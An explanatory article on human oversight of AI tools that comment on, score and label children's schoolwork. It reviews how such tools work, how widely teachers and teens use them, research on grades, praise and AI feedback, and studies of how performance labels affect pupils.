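# Human Oversight of AI Feedback on Children's Work

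## How software comments on, scores and sorts children's work

AI feedback on children's work is the use of software to comment on, mark or classify what schoolchildren write and solve. Machines have marked school tests since IBM introduced test-scoring equipment in the 1940s, but for most of that time automated marking meant multiple-choice questions (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*). That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Anyone can now paste in an essay and get several paragraphs of comments within seconds, and companies have built this into classroom products.

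Human oversight means that an adult checks this output and can change or reject it. The adult is usually a teacher, but at home it may be a caregiver, meaning a parent or another adult responsible for the child. Some products only comment on the work, while others also score it, put the child in a category or choose what she works on next, which gives the adult more to check.

### One essay, from prompt to next task

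Suppose a thirteen-year-old in eighth grade writes 300 words arguing that her school day should start later, and her class uses a platform called Colleague AI. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week trial of the platform in spring 2025, in which 21 teachers in Washington State used it with more than 600 students in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18). Several of the researchers work for the company behind the platform, which is a reason for caution about their praise.

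Before the child writes anything, the teacher sets the task and attaches a rubric, a written scoring guide that lists what she is looking for and what earns each mark. The platform can draft the rubric, and she can edit every line. Thirteen teachers answered the trial's survey on this feature. Over 60% said they could use the drafted rubrics, mostly after minor changes, and none reported making major ones.

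The child submits an essay, typed or handwritten, and the teacher, or the child if the teacher allows it, presses a button marked "AI grading". The platform then combines the essay, the rubric and some standing instructions about tone and length into a prompt, which is the text it sends to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that writes a reply to the text it is given). In classroom products, the child typically doesn't see the prompt.

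A prompt can also include a learner description, which is information about the child such as a disability, her home language or her past attainment. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) tested this by giving four language models middle-school persuasive essays with a note that the writer was an English language learner, had a learning disability or was a low achiever. Teachers can type in such a note, and children can also volunteer the information. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, 44% of those with a formal disability plan at school had set up or adjusted an AI tool to suit their learning needs, such as for audio narration or translation.

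The software returns a comment organised by the rubric. It might include praise for the girl's clear opening and a question about what evidence she has that tired students learn less. This is formative feedback if she can use it to improve this essay or the next one. The teacher always sees the comment, but the girl sees it only if the teacher has switched that option on. She can then revise her essay and submit it again. Otherwise, she submits once and waits for whatever her teacher decides to return.

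The platform also gives evaluative feedback, in the form of a score for how good the work is. In the trial's median classroom, 92.2% of submitted work received an AI score. Teachers made the final decision on grades, but some children saw the AI score first. An eleventh-grade English teacher told Tian and colleagues that students came to ask whether the score was accurate.

A score becomes a label when someone sets cut scores, the lowest scores that count for each level. Many American schools report attainment in levels such as "emerging", "developing", "proficient" and "advanced". If the cut score for "proficient" is 12 out of 16 and the girl's essay earns 11, her work is labeled "developing". More people see the label than the comment, because schools pass levels on to families, and other adults can act on a level without having read the essay.

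A child's next task may depend on her label or on the record of answers behind it. In Colleague AI the teacher chooses the task, helped by a summary page that lists each student's common questions and mistakes. Other products choose it automatically. Singapore's national learning platform includes an Adaptive Learning System that estimates from a student's answers which concepts she has mastered and recommends what to study next, according to OECD's *Teaching for today's world*. In the United States, i-Ready, DreamBox and ALEKS adjust to a child's progress in a similar way. Children and Screens, an organisation that publishes research guidance for families, classes them as adaptive programs that don't need text-writing AI. The child sees the exercise but may not see the estimate that led to it. If the software also blocks harder material, it limits what she can study.

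### Straight to the child, or by way of the teacher

Colleague AI has a switch that sets the route a comment takes, while in other tools the route is fixed. *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026) describes the use of CyberScholar, which sends comments directly to the student, by 143 students and five teachers in grades 7 to 11. The teacher influences the feedback mostly by loading her rubric, course materials and sample essays in advance. When a student submits a draft, the program searches these materials for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The student immediately gets comments and ratings on each criterion, and can revise and resubmit.

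In the opposite design, the software sends a draft comment to the teacher, who can pass it on, rewrite it or delete it. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) studies this arrangement and describes teachers as gatekeepers. The child waits longer, but the teacher has the chance to read every comment first.

Some tools are partly supervised. Children use Singapore's Learning Assistant, a chatbot that guides them with questions, without a teacher present, but teachers can cap the number of exchanges and look through the logs afterwards. A child who pastes her essay into a general chatbot at home has no such oversight unless a caregiver happens to look.

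### How a program produces a comment or a mark

A large language model writes its comment one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece in a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers when the prediction is off. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using examples of good replies and ratings of replies. Given the girl's essay and the rubric, the model calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. After "Your opening states a clear", the word "position" might get a high probability, "argument" a slightly lower one and "banana" almost none. The model picks one piece, adds it to the text and calculates again. Many current models produce lengthy working in the same way before they write the reply.

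Apart from what it learned in training about writing in general, the model has only the prompt's information about the child. The program usually picks with some randomness among likely pieces of text, so the same essay can get a different comment on a second run. If the prompt also asks for a score, the model generates it the same way, so a teacher checking the result may find that the score doesn't match the comment.

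Older scoring engines work differently, and they produce only a number. People first mark a large set of essays, often on a single question. A program measures features of each essay, such as its length, its spelling errors and its range of linking words, and then finds the weights that bring its predictions closest to the human marks. To score a new essay it measures the same features and adds them up:

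mark = starting value + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + ...

In an invented example, an engine starts at 1.0, adds 0.008 for each word, subtracts 0.2 for each spelling error per hundred words and adds 0.05 for each different linking word. The girl's essay has 300 words, two spelling errors per hundred words and ten different linking words, so its mark is 1.0 + 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 3.5 on a six-point scale. Another hundred words on any subject would raise the mark by 0.8 if the other measurements stayed the same.

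Real engines use many more features, and in newer ones a neural network finds its own, but they still learn to imitate human markers. *Automated assessment of non-native learner essays* (2016) shows how little of an essay's content such a model may use. The model's features did not include the writers' words and phrases, and the essay question entered only as a category. Some of the essays came from TOEFL, an English exam taken mainly by university applicants rather than schoolchildren, though the method is the same. An engine of this type gives the same essay the same mark every time, but a language model may not.

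### Who uses these tools, and for what

About six in ten American teachers now use AI, but few use it to grade or comment on children's work. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 62% of 590 teachers surveyed between August and October 2026 used AI in the classroom, up from 61% a year earlier and 34% in 2023. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), conducted in April and May, 62% of teachers had used AI for some part of their job. Of those, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other materials, and 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers.

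The international figure is similar, though older. Around a third of lower secondary teachers across OECD systems had used AI when surveyed in 2024, and 26% of those had used it to assess or grade work, which is again roughly 9% overall. Use of AI for any purpose varied widely, from about 75% of teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 20% in France and Japan.

Other surveys found more teachers using AI for marking. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 16% of US teachers graded with AI at least once a month. A Center for Democracy and Technology survey, which Vilcarino and Langreo (2025) report in *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students*, found 45% using AI for "grading tools". Part of that gap probably arises because the Center's survey covered only teachers of grades 6 to 12, and because they could count anything from an essay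 marker to a gradebook with an AI feature as a grading tool. The 45% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of teachers who let a language model mark essays. In early 2026, 58% of US public school teachers had no guidance from their school on using AI for grading and feedback, as Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*.

A larger share of teens than of teachers use AI for feedback on schoolwork. Common Sense Media found that 70% of American teens use AI for schoolwork, and 40% of those write their own answer and then get feedback on it from AI. That is about 28% of all teens, roughly three times the share of teachers who have used AI for marking or comments. Among teens who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini and 14% use purpose-built tutors, so teachers presumably never see much of this feedback.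 In the UK, the National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025) found that 20.7% of 13- to 18-year-olds who used AI at least monthly asked it for feedback on their writing.

US teenagers' use of AI for homework is rising, and faster in richer families. The share using it rose from 40% in May 2025 to 49% in May 2026, according to EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead*, which draws on surveys by the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Higher-Income Parents More Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that the share was 57% in families earning $150,000 or more and 43% in those earning under $50,000. The two groups had been level a year earlier.

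Younger children seldom use chatbots for schoolwork. In a state survey of 13,679 Georgia teachers, covered by the Statesboro Herald's *Survey finds mixed views on AI from Georgia teachers*, teachers described student use as rare in elementary school, at nearly a third in middle school and just over half in high school. Small children do use software that adapts to them. Adam Dubé of McGill University, quoted by Children and Screens, finds that over half of Canadian families with children between kindergarten and grade four use AI-enabled maths apps every week. He also says there is almost no research on how children that young learn with such systems.

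### Why schools want them

The eleventh-grade English teacher in the Colleague AI trial usually needed two to three weeks to return a set of essays, by which time a class has moved on to other work. Comments that arrive while a child is still working on a draft give the child a reason to go back to it, but a teacher with thirty essays can rarely comment on drafts more than once.

AI saves many teachers time, though the savings are modest. Among the AI users in the Ipsos survey, 56% saved at least an hour a week across all their tasks, while 14% saved nothing. These savings do not always shorten the working week. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* (August 2026) cites YouGov figures showing 35% working fewer hours and 55% working the same.

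Extra chances to revise also go unused unless someone plans for them. On average, only 8.7% of students in the Colleague AI trial submitted a piece of work more than once. The highest rate was 66.7%, in a classroom where the teacher had told students to send the software a first draft and use its comments in the final version.

### Where people disagree

Most of the argument is about which of these steps an adult has to take personally. Four positions come up repeatedly.

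- A teacher should read all of the children's work, since feedback also shows a child that someone has paid attention to her. Victor Lee of Stanford University makes the point about attention in Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, though Lee accepts AI help with scoring if teachers review it.
- AI may draft comments and scores, but a teacher must approve them before they reach the child.
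- AI may comment to the child directly but should not grade, which is close to where many teachers in the Colleague AI trial ended up.
- Automated scoring can be fairer than teachers, because it holds every child to one guide. Colleague AI's developers advertise assessment that is "faster, fairer", and the teacher Jen Roberts makes a broader case for AI as a route to fairer classrooms in an interview with Béchard, in *A veteran teacher explains how to use AI in the classroom*.

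## What makes feedback formative, and whether software can give it

Whether an adult needs to approve a comment or score depends partly on how it affects the child who gets it. Researchers studied these effects for decades before language models existed, mostly with feedback from people, and much of what they learned applies to software too.

### Where the distinction comes from

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the term "formative" in *The Methodology of Evaluation* (1967) to describe evaluating a new curriculum while its developers could still change it. A "summative" evaluation judged the finished curriculum. Benjamin Bloom and other education researchers soon applied both words to the testing of pupils.

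In *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989), the Australian researcher Royce Sadler argued that for information to help a learner, she must know what good work looks like, compare her own work with it and then act to narrow the gap. Sadler called information that never leads to action "dangling data". One of his examples was a summary grade, which packs so much into one symbol that a pupil can't tell what to change.

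Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam's *Assessment and Classroom Learning* (1998) also defines formative assessment by its use, and counts use by teachers as well as pupils. A quiz is formative if the teacher changes a later lesson because of it. John Hattie and Helen Timperley's *The Power of Feedback* (2007) defines feedback more broadly, as information from a teacher, book, parent or other source about someone's performance or understanding. Hattie and Timperley thought good feedback should help a learner answer three questions, about what she is aiming for, how she is doing and what to do next.

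A comment that a child ignores is not feedback by Sadler's definition, but by Hattie and Timperley's it is feedback that failed. In practice, a more useful test is whether the child could use the comment, because a teacher can judge that before sending it. By that test, formative feedback is information about a piece of work that the child can use to improve it or the next piece. Evaluative feedback is a judgement of how good the work or the child is, such as a grade, rank or level. Some feedback is both, because a child can act on some judgements.

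A comment can look formative and still give a pupil nothing to act on. Wiliam tells of a pupil whose teacher wrote that he should make his scientific investigations more systematic. When Wiliam asked what he would do differently, the boy said that if he had known how to be more systematic, he would have done it the first time. No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments, includes the story in its post *Is AI feedback true but useless?* and calls such comments "true but useless".

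### Some hard cases

Suppose the platform returns the thirteen-year-old's essay on school start times with a colour-coded rubric, green for organisation and red for evidence. She can see which part is weakest, which a total score would not show her. Whether she can improve it depends on the words in the red box. "Limited use of evidence" only repeats the colour. She can act on "Each reason needs a fact, an example or a source", provided she can still revise or will write another argument soon.

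A progress bar that fills as a child finishes exercises shows how much she has done, but not how well. If the bar shows skills mastered, it is an evaluation. It becomes formative if she can open it, find a skill she has not mastered and practise it.

"Great job!" is an evaluation with no detail. A child who has just tried a new kind of opening might take it as a reason to use that kind again, but she would be guessing what was praised.

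Some tools mix the two kinds of feedback in one sentence. The *Progressay final report* from NCFE, a British awarding body, describes software that told pupils how many spelling errors they had made and that this was in line with the class average. A pupil could use the count to go back and look for the errors, but the comparison with the average would only help her decide whether to worry.

A score can have a formative use even if only the teacher sees it. It isn't feedback to the child, but the teacher can use it to plan lessons that improve the child's learning. In No More Marking's *What kind of student feedback do teachers think is best?*, teachers preferred a report with data for themselves to a simpler one for pupils, and most often asked for a summary of the whole year group. The company concluded that teachers wanted to teach a lesson on the common problems instead of handing out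 individual comments. A teacher writing in Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026) does this without AI, listing problems while scoring essays and building the next lesson around the list.

### Comments, grades or both

The experiment that critics of grading cite most often is Butler's *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988). Butler randomly assigned twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes in four Israeli city schools to get comments, grades or both, with four classes in each group. The pupils she analysed were just under twelve years old on average.

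In the first session the pupils made words out of a set of letters and took a test of creative thinking. Two days later they got this work back with their feedback and did a second set of tasks, expecting the same kind of feedback again. Three hours later they got the second set back and did a final set, which they knew nobody would mark.

Each comment was one sentence that named something the child had done adequately and something to improve. For example, a pupil might read that she had thought of quite a few correct words and could perhaps think of more long ones. The grades ranged from 40 to 99, and the experimenters told pupils that a grade showed how they had done compared with the rest of the class. Butler analysed the results of 132 pupils whose school marks put them in the top or bottom quarter of their class. The table gives their average scores on the word task, where a short word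 earned one point and a long word two.

| Feedback | Stronger pupils, first session | Stronger pupils, last session | Weaker pupils, first session | Weaker pupils, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 18.8 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Grade only | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Grade and comment | 19.6 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

Pupils who got both grades and comments did worst. On the creative task, the two graded groups finished level, well below the comment group. Interest began at about 6 on a seven-point scale in all the groups and ended at about 6.5 in the comment group, 4.4 in the grade group and 4.9 in the group that got both.

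These differences are large, but the experiment was short and used puzzles, so it can't show how a year of graded essays affects pupils. Butler also assigned whole classes but analysed pupils as individuals, which makes the results look more certain than twelve classes can justify. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler and Nisan (1986) gave 261 sixth-graders comments, grades or no feedback, and the comment group again showed more interest and performed better than the other two.

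Koenka and colleagues (2021) pooled many such studies in *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation and achievement*. They found that pupils who got grades achieved less and were less motivated than pupils who got comments. Compared with no feedback, however, grades raised achievement while lowering pupils' motivation to learn for its own sake. A school that dropped grades without replacing them might therefore lower its pupils' achievement.

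### Feedback that lowers performance

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) found that feedback of any kind can make performance worse. They pooled studies, many of them of adults, that made 607 comparisons between people who got feedback and people who did not. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which is conventionally between a small and a medium effect and would lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile. But in more than a third of cases the people with feedback did worse, as Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues recount in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (2025). Some of those negative results will be chance, but a third is too many for chance alone to explain.

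Kluger and DeNisi's explanation was that feedback tends to help when it directs a person's attention to the task and how to do it better, and tends to hurt when it directs her attention to herself, for instance to whether she is clever. This fits Butler's results, since the comments she used were about words and the grades were about rank.

A larger and more recent review by Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie covered 435 studies and found that feedback had an average effect size of 0.48. Feedback that explained what to do and why had about four times the effect of simple rewards and punishments. Software can produce explanations easily, which is the best theoretical reason to expect its feedback to help.

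### Does a grade cancel the comment beside it?

Many teachers have drawn a general rule from Butler's experiment: a comment with a grade next to it is wasted effort. CyberScholar, which sends pupils comments and ratings together, would fall foul of that rule, as would Colleague AI whenever a teacher lets pupils see both. The argument goes like this:

1. A child who gets a grade and a comment attends mainly to the grade.
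2. The grade makes her think about how she ranks, and not about the work.
3. While she is thinking about her rank, she doesn't act on the comment.
4. A comment she doesn't act on can't improve her work.

There is decent evidence that children given both a grade and a comment attend mainly to the grade. When Butler asked pupils to recall their feedback, 95% of those who got only a comment remembered at least part of it. Of those who also got a grade, 45% remembered any of the comment, while nearly all remembered the grade.

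There is even stronger evidence that pupils given a grade with a comment fail to act on the comment. Among pupils whose comment said they could write more long words, 92% of those given only comments went on to do so, compared with 35% of those also given grades. In the graded group, 25% of the pupils whose comment was about short words also wrote more long words, so the content of the advice made very little difference to that group.

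The step about rank is the weak one, at least for modern classrooms. Butler's grades explicitly compared children with their classmates. A rubric score of 2 out of 4 for evidence compares the essay with a written standard and refers to something on the page, so it might keep a child's attention on the work. Her experiment did not test that kind of score. But children can still quickly compare their rubric scores with their classmates'.

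Children and parents want to know where they stand, and they are entitled to. A run of friendly, specific comments can hide the fact that a child is two years behind. The wish to know starts early. A reader of No More Marking's blog, a former local authority adviser, recalled a school that wrote lengthy comments on the work of four- and five-year-olds because, as the head openly said, parents came in every morning to look at the books. Families should therefore get an evaluation at some point, but the grade doesn't have to arrive with the comment. A teacher can send comments on the draft and a grade on the final version.

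Age and attainment also complicate the rule. Butler expected grades to do less harm before about fourth grade, because younger children tend to judge themselves by the task and their own past work. She tested only older children, though. The high achievers in her study stayed interested as long as they expected more grades and lost interest once the grades stopped. Alli Klapp (2015) compared Swedish pupils whose municipalities graded them in sixth grade with pupils whose municipalities did not. Among low-ability pupils, those who had received grades got lower marks in later years and were less likely to finish upper secondary school.

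The evidence indicates that, from about the age of eleven, a grade ranking a child against her classmates makes her much less likely to use the comment beside it, and that the harm is probably greater for weaker pupils. It is too strong to say that the grade "cancels" the comment.

### Praise

Praise can work like a grade. In an earlier experiment, *Task-involving and ego-involving properties of evaluation* (1987), Butler compared individual comments with grades, standardised praise and no feedback. Interest and performance were highest after comments. The children who got praise, like those who got grades, tended to attribute their efforts to a concern with how able they looked.

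Ryan and Deci (1989), in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, objected that Butler had misdescribed their theory of motivation and overlooked relevant studies. They still called the data very interesting, so the dispute was only over why praise had acted like grades.

What children are praised for may matter. Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck (1998) gave fifth-graders some puzzles, told them they had done well, and praised some for being smart and others for working hard. In the first of their six studies, with 128 children, 67% of those praised for intelligence then preferred tasks that would make them look good over tasks they would learn from, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. After a set of puzzles that was too hard, the children praised for intelligence did worse on the next set, while those praised for effort improved.

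Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) tried to repeat this result with more than 600 Chinese schoolchildren across their studies and found no significant effect of intelligence praise on performance. It still makes sense to prefer comments on what the child did, because she can do it again, but the claim that calling a child clever damages her work is less certain than its popularity suggests.

Exaggerated praise is a separate problem. Eddie Brummelman and colleagues (2014) had 240 Dutch children aged about 8 to 12 copy a Van Gogh painting. Each child then got a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful", called it "incredibly beautiful" or gave no praise, and chose which pictures to copy next. After the inflated praise, children with low self-esteem chose easier pictures, while those with high self-esteem chose harder ones. In the same project, adults were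 more inclined to give inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, the same group it discouraged from trying harder pictures.

AI feedback often errs on this side. Kaliisa and colleagues describe a comparison by Guo and Wang (2024) in which ChatGPT gave more praise and more direct instructions than Chinese teachers of English, who gave more information and asked more questions. Undergraduates wrote the essays in that study, but there are signs of the same problem in schools. An eleventh-grade teacher told Tian and colleagues that students asked her whether Colleague AI's scores were accurate because some feedback "was so positive, yet the score was low". A child who believes such a positive comment has no reason to revise.

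AI feedback does not always over-praise, however. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Cooperative Pre-Service Teacher and Generative AI Writing Feedback* compared the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot with trainee teachers. Interviewees complained that the bot offered few encouraging words and sometimes sounded indifferent, and its feedback was more corrective than the trainees'. How much a program praises depends on the model and the prompt, and even on who the child is, since Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, reports that feedback shifts with a pupil's described identity. A teacher testing a tool could give it a weak essay and check whether the reply would make the weakness clear to the child.

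### Do comments from software help children?

Teachers disagree about whether the comments are good enough to use. In Tian and colleagues' survey of 13 teachers, 57% found Colleague AI's feedback clear and actionable, 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. Each teacher accounts for about eight percentage points. It matters more whether children who get such comments write better.

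Kaliisa and colleagues pooled 41 studies, with 4,813 students, that compared AI feedback with feedback from teachers or classmates. Students who got AI feedback did slightly better, by 0.25 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the true average could be a small disadvantage or a fairly large advantage. Kaliisa and colleagues conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. That is a generous reading, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The results also varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.87 to 1.37. The review offers little evidence about children, since at least 34 of the 41 studies took place at universities. Only five studies used generative AI, because the search for studies dates from January 2024.

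The meta-analysis *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* is more relevant to schools. It found no significant difference between secondary and university students. Automated feedback improved the deeper qualities of writing by 0.31 straight after the intervention and by 0.54 at a later test. However, most of that benefit came from older tools, and the effects of ChatGPT feedback were not statistically significant. Little of the learning carried over to new writing tasks.

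The averages may also be unreliable. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses on AI and learning of all kinds, and found strong signs that studies with impressive results were more likely to be published. Correcting for this publication bias cut the average effect to about 0.20, roughly a third of the uncorrected figure. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published by NEPC, an American education policy centre, Ben Williamson describes the retraction of a much-cited meta-analysis that had reported benefits from ChatGPT. Many of the studies behind such reviews gave the ChatGPT group different teaching as well as a different tool, so nobody can tell which helped.

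Individual school trials are therefore more informative than the pooled figures. In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer et al., 2024), 459 upper secondary students learning English as a foreign language wrote an argumentative essay and then revised it. One group received comments from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and the other received none. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations and raised motivation. Because the trial was randomised, the comments probably caused the gain, but it is small for a comparison with no feedback, and software did the scoring. Newer models write much better comments than GPT-3.5, but students may or may not do more with them.

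#### The redrafting projects in English primary schools

No More Marking has run much larger projects with younger children. Year 6 pupils, aged 10 and 11, wrote a piece, got a mix of human and AI feedback, and then redrafted their work. *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?* reports that in 2025 the average for 2,651 pupils rose from 545 to 557 on the company's scale, an effect size of 0.3. In 2026 nearly 9,000 pupils in 211 schools gained 8 points, or about 0.2. Yet 38% of pupils in 2025 and about 36% in 2026 scored lower on the redraft.

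Some of these drops are noise, so they don't show that feedback harmed more than a third of the children. A child's score changes from one day to the next even if her writing doesn't. If repeated scores for the same pupils correlated at 0.84, which is respectable for a writing test, and every child had truly gained 0.2 standard deviations, about 36% would still have scored lower the second time. The same calculation accounts for the 2025 drops only if the correlation was as low as about 0.5, which is poor, so some of those pupils probably did write worse. One teacher who took part suggested this was because stronger writers tended to start a new story, while weaker ones went back and fixed the old one.

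The average gain is also hard to interpret, because there was no control group of pupils who redrafted without feedback, and most people improve a piece of writing on a second attempt. The AI was not the only source of help either. In No More Marking's *How do students redraft their writing?*, a teacher explains that she handed out the AI reports, had pupils try the multiple-choice questions that came with them, and then went through every target with the whole class. A pupil in No More Marking's *Do students respond to feedback?* got questions on run-on sentences and then corrected a run-on sentence in her opening paragraph. That is formative feedback as Sadler described it, but the questions and the lesson may have helped more than the written comment. The company itself suspects that the questions are more useful.

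#### What is left when the tool is gone

Feedback can improve a draft without making the child a better writer. If a program supplies a missing sentence and the child pastes it in, the draft improves but the child hasn't practised writing it. Fabienne van der Kleij of the Australian Council for Educational Research points out in Teacher magazine's *Expert insights* that pupils mostly make superficial changes in response to comments on their writing, and that constant feedback can make them dependent on it. A teacher in *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* similarly worried about CyberScholar's very specific suggestions, and wanted students to keep doing "the heavy intellectual lifting".

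The school trials by Meyer and No More Marking stopped at the revision, so the clearest comparison of the two outcomes comes from university students. *Revising with Humans and AI* (Han and Wang, 2026) followed 109 Chinese first-year students of English for six weeks. The class with AI feedback beat the class with teacher feedback by 0.96 standard deviations on the first revision, but the teacher's class was ahead by 0.59 on a later piece of new writing. There was only one class per condition, so a difference between the classes could explain part of this, but a reversal of that size is a good reason not to judge a tool by revisions alone. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), which reports the FeedbackWriter trial with 354 undergraduates, also measured revised drafts, as did *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* (Liu and Shi, 2026), a randomised study of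 287 undergraduates. Liu and Shi found AI and teacher comments equally good for the revision, but students who heard from the teacher enjoyed the work more, largely, it seems, because they felt a connection to the person who had read it.

One large school trial did measure how pupils wrote without the tool's help. Bruno Ferman, Lycia Lima and Flavio Riva randomly assigned 178 public schools in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo to three groups. In two of them, final-year pupils practised essays on a platform called Letrus. Software alone scored and commented on the essays in one group, and human graders added to its feedback in the other. Both versions raised pupils' essay scores in the national university entrance exam by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the third group, which had neither. This is a small effect, and the human graders added nothing measurable to it. The software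 was of a kind that predates ChatGPT. The state extended Letrus to all its public school seniors in 2022, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The closure of the US aid agency USAID in 2025 ended a planned evaluation that would have followed 100,000 students in another state into university and work.

There is no such result yet for primary pupils. When a reader asked about a control group, Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking conceded the point and described the experiment she would like to run. Year 5 pupils would redraft with AI feedback and then write something new in Year 6, and the company would compare their progress with about ten years of records from before it used AI.

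## What a label does to a child

A label is a category attached to a child or a piece of work, such as "below standard", "at risk" or "AI-written". Other people can act on a label, so it can change a child's schooling even if she never sees it, whereas comments mostly affect a child through her own reading of them.

### How a label differs from a score or a comment

A label is coarser than a score or a comment. If "developing" covers scores from 8 to 11, the girl whose essay on school start times scored 11 gets the same label as a classmate who scored 8, but a different label from one who scored 12.

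A label is also easier to pass on than a comment. A comment tends to stay with the essay because it makes little sense alone, but a label such as "developing" fits in a spreadsheet column that next year's teacher can use to sort the class into groups.

The line between labels and other feedback is not always clear. If a school sends everyone who scored under 12 to a catch-up class, it has labelled those children, even if the group has no name. A comment such as "weak on evidence" becomes a label when somebody records it in a child's file. "AI-written" formally describes an essay, but it amounts to accusing the child of cheating, so any action adults take on it will be directed at the child. If an adaptive program marks a skill "not mastered" and picks exercises accordingly, that is also a label, even if no person ever reads it.

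Some labels are wrong, especially near a cut score. Even an accurate label may change what happens to a child, and that effect is harder to measure.

### One mark apart in Massachusetts

Pupils with better labels do better later, but they were usually better at the subject to begin with. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers compare pupils just above a cut score with pupils just below it. The two groups are almost equally skilled, and which label a pupil gets depends largely on luck on the day. Statisticians call this a regression-discontinuity design.

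Suppose that 50% of pupils three marks below the cut score later go to college, 51% of those two marks below and 52% of those one mark below. On that trend, 53% of pupils exactly at the cut score should go. If 58% go, the label has probably added five percentage points. In practice, researchers fit a line on each side of the cut score and estimate the jump between them:

chance of college = a + b × distance + jump × above + c × distance × above

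Here "distance" is the number of marks between the pupil's score and the cut score, and "above" is 1 for pupils who reached the cut score and 0 for those who did not. The numbers a, b and c set the height and slopes of the lines. The method works only if pupils cannot control which side of the cut score they fall on and nothing else changes at that score. The result applies only to pupils close to the cut score.

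*How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2011) applied this design to Massachusetts state maths tests from 2003 to 2007. Pupils got a score from 200 to 280 and one of four labels: "Warning" or "Failing" below 220, "Needs Improvement" from 220, "Proficient" from 240 and "Advanced" from 260. After the test, the state set the number of marks needed for each label, so pupils could not aim for a cutoff.

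The researchers studied pupils from low-income families in 22 urban districts and looked only at labels with no official consequences. They left out the tenth-grade pass mark because pupils had to reach it to graduate. The "Advanced" label could help a tenth-grader win a state scholarship, so they also excluded pupils it might have helped to win one.

Tenth-graders whose test scores just earned the label "Advanced" were 5.1 percentage points more likely to enrol in college within a year of their expected graduation than those who just missed it. This is a large effect for a one-word label, given that fewer than 60% of pupils near the cut score enrolled. Among pupils who had said in a survey before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college, the label raised enrolment by 9.9 points, from about 39% to 49%. It had no clear effect on those who already planned to go.

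Results at the other cut scores were weaker. Eighth-graders who scored just above "Warning" were 2.1 percentage points more likely to enrol, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. "Proficient" made no difference in either grade, and neither did "Advanced" in eighth grade. One clear result in five comparisons could be luck. However, the effect was larger among pupils without college plans, as one would expect if the label changes minds.

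The report sent to families also gave the exact score and a range showing its uncertainty, so the label added no information. Papay and colleagues suggest that people used the label as a shortcut, or that a word like "Advanced" stirs feelings that a number doesn't.

### A larger study in Michigan

*The Effect of Test Score Performance Labels on Post-Secondary Educational Outcomes* (Brownstein, 2023) used the same design with records of about 717,000 Michigan pupils who took eleventh-grade tests between the 2007–08 and 2013–14 school years. Those who just reached "Advanced" in maths were 0.2 percentage points less likely ever to enrol in college, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Escaping the lowest label made no clear difference either.

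Brownstein estimated 168 effects, covering two subjects, two cut scores, six outcomes and seven groups of pupils. He calculated each one three times, including only pupils within a narrow, medium or wide distance of the cut score. Chance alone would make about eight of the 168 look significant at any one distance. Only one was significant at all three, and he concluded that there was no evidence of a large effect.

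The Michigan and Massachusetts results may differ partly because a better label had little room to raise college enrolment in Michigan, where 91% of disadvantaged pupils with one of the top two maths labels went to college at some point. Papay and colleagues counted only enrolment within a year, so their result could include pupils who merely went sooner. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 74% of the same Michigan pupils enrolled in a four-year college, and the "Advanced" label did not raise that figure. Avoiding the lowest maths label also did not raise enrolment among disadvantaged pupils, 67% of whom enrolled.

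Brownstein did not look separately at pupils without college plans, the group that responded most in Massachusetts. The two studies are compatible if a label can sway an undecided pupil but makes little difference to most others, because a state-wide average would hide such an effect.

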